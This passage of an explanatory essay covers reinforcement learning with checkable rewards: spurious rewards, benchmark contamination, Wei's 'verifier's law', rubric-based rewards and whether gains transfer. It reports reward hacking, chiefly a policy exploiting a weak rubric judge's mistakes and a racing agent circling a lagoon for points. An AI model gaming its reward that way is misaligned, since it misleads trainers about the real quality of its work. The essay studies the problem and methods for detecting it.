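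The remaining explanation is that a strong enough model can improve even with uninformative marks. According to Gupta and Joshi, supporters of this view argue that the clipping bias is too small to act as a signal, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipping under random marks mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. It also argues that its training problems were not in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data, but the model could still have memorized the test problems. The experiment with random calculations is evidence against the strong-model explanation, because a strong model should have improved there too, but calculation is a narrow test.

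More than one of these explanations may be right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens instead of problems and assigned the marks by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out a useful habit, which some random updates then reinforce. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

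### What this means for earlier experiments

Under all three explanations, a higher score on an old benchmark does not show that the reward taught the model anything. Part of the rise may come from a starting score that was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that much of the apparent gain from training disappears if the untrained model answers without the usual chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model given a better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples.

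Results for Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 are the most doubtful, including the finding that training still works with 40% of questions reversed. Contamination also affects the pass@k dispute. It probably helps the base model, because a problem counts as solved if a memorized answer appears once in 256 attempts.

Experiments with freshly generated problems are safer because memorized answers cannot explain a gain. In the arithmetic study with planted checker errors, training with a correct checker roughly quadrupled Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on new sums. But the trained model's accuracy was no higher than the share of sums that the untrained model had solved at least once in 16 attempts, so the training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable.

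### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because larger experiments are expensive. The training runs were often small too. Chen and colleagues' run went through the same 7,500 problems 20 times, for a total of about 1.2 million attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, made more than four times as many attempts. If repeated training on problems the model has already solved causes much of the loss in coverage, a developer with a larger and more varied set of problems can avoid part of that loss.

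A model of any size earns no reward for a solution it never produces in training, but the range of solutions it produces can grow as it trains. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so it had no skill at Go to make more reliable. In the multiplication experiments, models learned to solve long problems they had always failed, because practice on shorter ones had strengthened the skills they needed. A frontier model could learn to solve new kinds of problems in the same way if its training includes enough problems of intermediate difficulty.

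Outsiders can measure how often this happens only if a developer releases versions of the model from both before and after the training. A finished system's achievements don't show where its abilities came from. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, cannot have been memorized, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before November 2026. But the proof alone isn't enough to determine how much of the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, or the computation spent on the search.

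## Which tasks suit outcome-based training, and how far the gains carry over

In games, mathematics and programming, a program can check the result. The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this observation into a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to this law, the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei calls the relation "proportional" but gives no scale for measuring how checkable a task is, so the law is a rule of thumb.

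Wei lists five conditions for an easily checked task. Here they are, applied to four cases:

| Condition | Contest program | Chess game | Legal brief | Three-year business plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good result is | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Yes, once the game ends | No | No, it takes three years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only if a model is the judge | No |
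| The mark closely follows quality | Mostly, but tests miss some bugs | Yes, over many games | Weakly, since a good brief can lose | Weakly, since luck matters |
| Attempts can be ranked | By tests passed | By win rate | Roughly | By profit, afterwards |

The last condition matters least. As Wei points out, averaging many pass/fail marks also gives a graded score.

Legal briefs only partly suit outcome-based training. A program can check whether the cited judgments exist and whether the quotations are accurate, but not whether the argument is persuasive. A court's decision takes months and depends on the facts as well as the brief.

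For the business plan, delay is a bigger problem than luck. Suppose that good plans make a profit 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. Profit is then a very noisy checker, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 40% each, but $J$ is still 0.2, so the average update would favour good plans. However, each update has to wait for the results. At three years each, the 10,400 updates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed would take 31,200 years. A trainer could use the first month's sales instead, but that is a different target, and a plan can meet it by selling at a loss.

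Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests.

### Two further conditions

Wei's law covers tasks that are "possible to solve", but training also requires the policy to succeed sometimes. Lean can easily check a proof of a famous conjecture, but if every attempt fails, the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. The small Qwen model that never learned five-digit multiplication had the same problem. Trainers can often get around this by using easier versions of the task, as AlphaProof did with variants of olympiad problems.

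The checker also has to measure what the designer wants throughout training. Wei's fourth condition, that the score should closely track quality, is similar. But a score that tracks quality on the model's current outputs may stop doing so as training changes those outputs. In the boat-racing game, a high score probably went with good racing until the agent found the lagoon.

### When checking is harder than producing

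Wei's law grew out of the idea that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Wei also gives examples of the reverse, such as proposing a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a second, while finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Checking an answer can be impossible in general even when producing one is easy. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that just prints "1", but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

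This is less of an obstacle to training than it sounds, because a checker does not have to handle every program. It could run each one for a minute and reject any still running. It would wrongly reject some slow programs, but the policy would learn to write programs that stop quickly. A checker can also require evidence. Someone given only the product of two large primes may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can check easily if given the factors too. A Lean proof similarly makes a theorem easy to check.

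It is harder to give evidence that something is absent than that it is present. A security hole in a program is usually easy to confirm once somebody points to it, but showing that the program has none means accounting for every possible input and every trick an attacker might use. A trainer could reward a second model for finding holes, but its failure to find one wouldn't prove that none exists. Training makes this worse because it favors programs that pass the check, including those with holes that the second model tends to miss.

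Outcome-based training needs a quick and reliable way to check answers, but checking an answer doesn't have to be easier than producing one. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where the two take about the same work. A model can still train on such sums because an ordinary program does them instantly and without mistakes.

### Rubrics and reference answers

For tasks without an exact check, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one particular question. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is

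$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 5 points for a warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting another painkiller and 2 for advising the patient to ask a pharmacist. A reply that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

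*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an exact check is a special case of this formula, with a single criterion tested by a program. With a rubric, however, $s_k$ usually comes from a language model, which can make errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used exact checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Other researchers have used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that an answer checker would accept.

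Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable such rewards are. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, changing only the judge, which was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models not used in training scored the same replies against the same rubrics.

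Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

So most of the apparent late progress with the weak judge was spurious. Its most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to mark a multi-part criterion as met when the reply met only some of the parts, such as naming a drug but not the dose. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

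The medical runs showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors. Rubric training raised the score with both judges, but the gain was larger and lasted longer with the strong one. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 at the end of the run and was still rising.

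But a better judge can't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical replies from the model trained with the strong judge and from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored higher than the original's for completeness (+1.07) but lower for accuracy (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) and conciseness (−2.91).

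A likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or for leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but nobody can list all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. The policy learned to write longer replies with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. This explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each setting only once, and every judge in these comparisons was a language model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks a similar gap between a training judge and a stronger one, also cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

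The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to the same replies without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score was still rising at the end. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that they can see exactly when a policy begins to exploit them.

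Another kind of reward needs a reference answer $y^*$ but no judge. The policy reads the question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. The trainer then calculates how probable the policy finds the reference answer after that reasoning, and uses this probability as the reward. For short answers, this is an exact check with less noise, because

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]=P(\text{the policy's answer is } y^*).$$

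If good reasoning makes the right answer 80% likely, an exact check of one sampled answer gives a reward of 1 or 0, while the new reward is the probability itself, 0.8. Unlike the result of an exact check, this reward depends on the policy's own parameters, so the gradient has an extra term that directly trains the policy to give the reference answer.

Long answers are harder to score by the probability of a reference text. If each token of a 500-token reference has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. A designer can average over the tokens instead, but the average measures how well the reasoning predicts the reference's wording rather than the chance of success. A sound legal brief that argues the case differently from the reference would score badly. Fixed checkers avoid this problem in database queries by comparing results instead of text.

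### Whether the gains carry over

Training on checkable tasks might also improve a model at other kinds of work, but opinions differ on how much. Ord predicted in June 2026 that the gains on uncheckable tasks would be weaker and level off at a lower point. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by AI agents.

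In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added tasks that call for judgement to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

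These results show a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In one of Todd's examples, experts and models both score over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts' and will match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

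This is good evidence that progress extends beyond mathematics and code, but weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can check, because a trend line requires a score. Once experts have scored a thousand arguments, their scores can serve as an answer key, and a developer could train a model on something similar. Some of Todd's other evidence, such as the share of book revenue that goes to partly AI-written books, measures sales rather than quality.

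The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Newsroom America reports that the length of the tasks models could complete had been doubling every four months on METR's original plot. At that rate, a two-year lag is six doublings, or a factor of 64. Suppose models can do checkable tasks that take a person 64 hours and uncheckable tasks that take one hour. A year later, the figures would be 512 and 8 hours. The lag would still be two years, as Todd says, but the difference would have grown from 63 hours to 504, which someone could fairly call a growing chasm.

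None of this shows whether training on checkable tasks *causes* improvement elsewhere. For that we need a comparison of the same model before and after such training. Cheng and colleagues made one as part of their study of reasoning methods, using the two models they had trained only on mathematics problems:

| Test | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Gemma-3-12B before | Gemma-3-12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
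| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Of 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. Training on the same problems made Qwen better at planning and worse with tools, but had the opposite effect on Gemma. Training the models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions did more harm. Gemma then got worse on all 14 tests, although several scores of exactly zero suggest that this was partly because it had stopped answering in the required form.

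Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple model in which a policy first picks a method and then carries it out. Training makes the methods that solved the mathematics problems more common, both on those problems and on others that the policy treats as similar. This helps if the methods work on the new task and hurts if they crowd out one that the task needs. The result therefore depends on the training problems, the new task and the policy's habits before training.

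All of these tests are scored automatically, so they show how far the gains carry over to other checkable tasks. There is less evidence for open-ended work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was excellent at competition mathematics but poor at writing replies that people like, and the finished R1 became good at it only after other kinds of training. That suggests the mathematics training was not enough, though without the base model's score we can't tell whether it helped a little. A direct test would train a model on checkable tasks alone and have experts judge legal briefs or research proposals it wrote before and after, without knowing which were which.

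### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

Recent results in mathematics appear to strongly support Wei's law. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. The count appeared less than two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

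Ranking problems by mentions avoids selecting them because AI had solved them. OpenAI's October 2026 release suggests a different success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or roughly 9%, and that 63% of the 372 were full solutions.

Counterexamples are often easy to check by calculation, but they do not account for most of AI's success in mathematics. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share at 21% for OpenAI's release.

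How much credit AI deserves is less clear, because people also solved some of the recent problems with heavy help from AI. In *open problems*, its benchmark of unsolved mathematics, Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It left out one solution because an author said that drawing a sharp line between the human and AI contributions would be practically impossible.

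The count of solved problems doesn't show that checkability caused the progress. Mathematicians could check proofs just as well in 1992, so checkability alone can't explain a jump in 2026. Something else must have changed, such as the models, the amount of training or the computation spent on each problem. Checkability may have allowed those changes to produce results, but the count can't separate its effect from theirs.

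A fair comparison with a field like business strategy is also impossible, because nobody can certify answers to its hundred hardest questions and so nobody can count how many AI has settled. Wei's evidence, which is that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them, has the same problem. Wei adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, we would rarely see AI's progress on hard-to-check tasks, whether it was fast or slow.

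Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and its results are written down in great detail for a model to learn from. Both differences from other work could matter. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) offers a rival explanation for AI's uneven abilities, suggesting that models lack training data for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as emotional intelligence and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. On this view, a model could be weak at a task because the skill leaves few traces in text, however easy the result is to check.

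Even if AI does better on some tasks because their answers can be checked, outcome-based training may not be how checking helps. A checker also helps a system search for an answer without retraining, as in AlphaEvolve. Wei calls this a very clever form of guess-and-check. AlphaEvolve's successes would support the claim that checkable problems are easier for AI, but they wouldn't show that training had produced a better model.

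Experiments that change only the checker are better evidence about training. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the model, questions and training settings the same in their medical runs, and the more reliable judge led to a higher HealthBench score that didn't later fall. The arithmetic experiments with planted errors also changed only the checker, and they support the same conclusion. Reliable checking clearly matters for models of this size, but these experiments can't show how much of the recent progress in mathematics is due to it.
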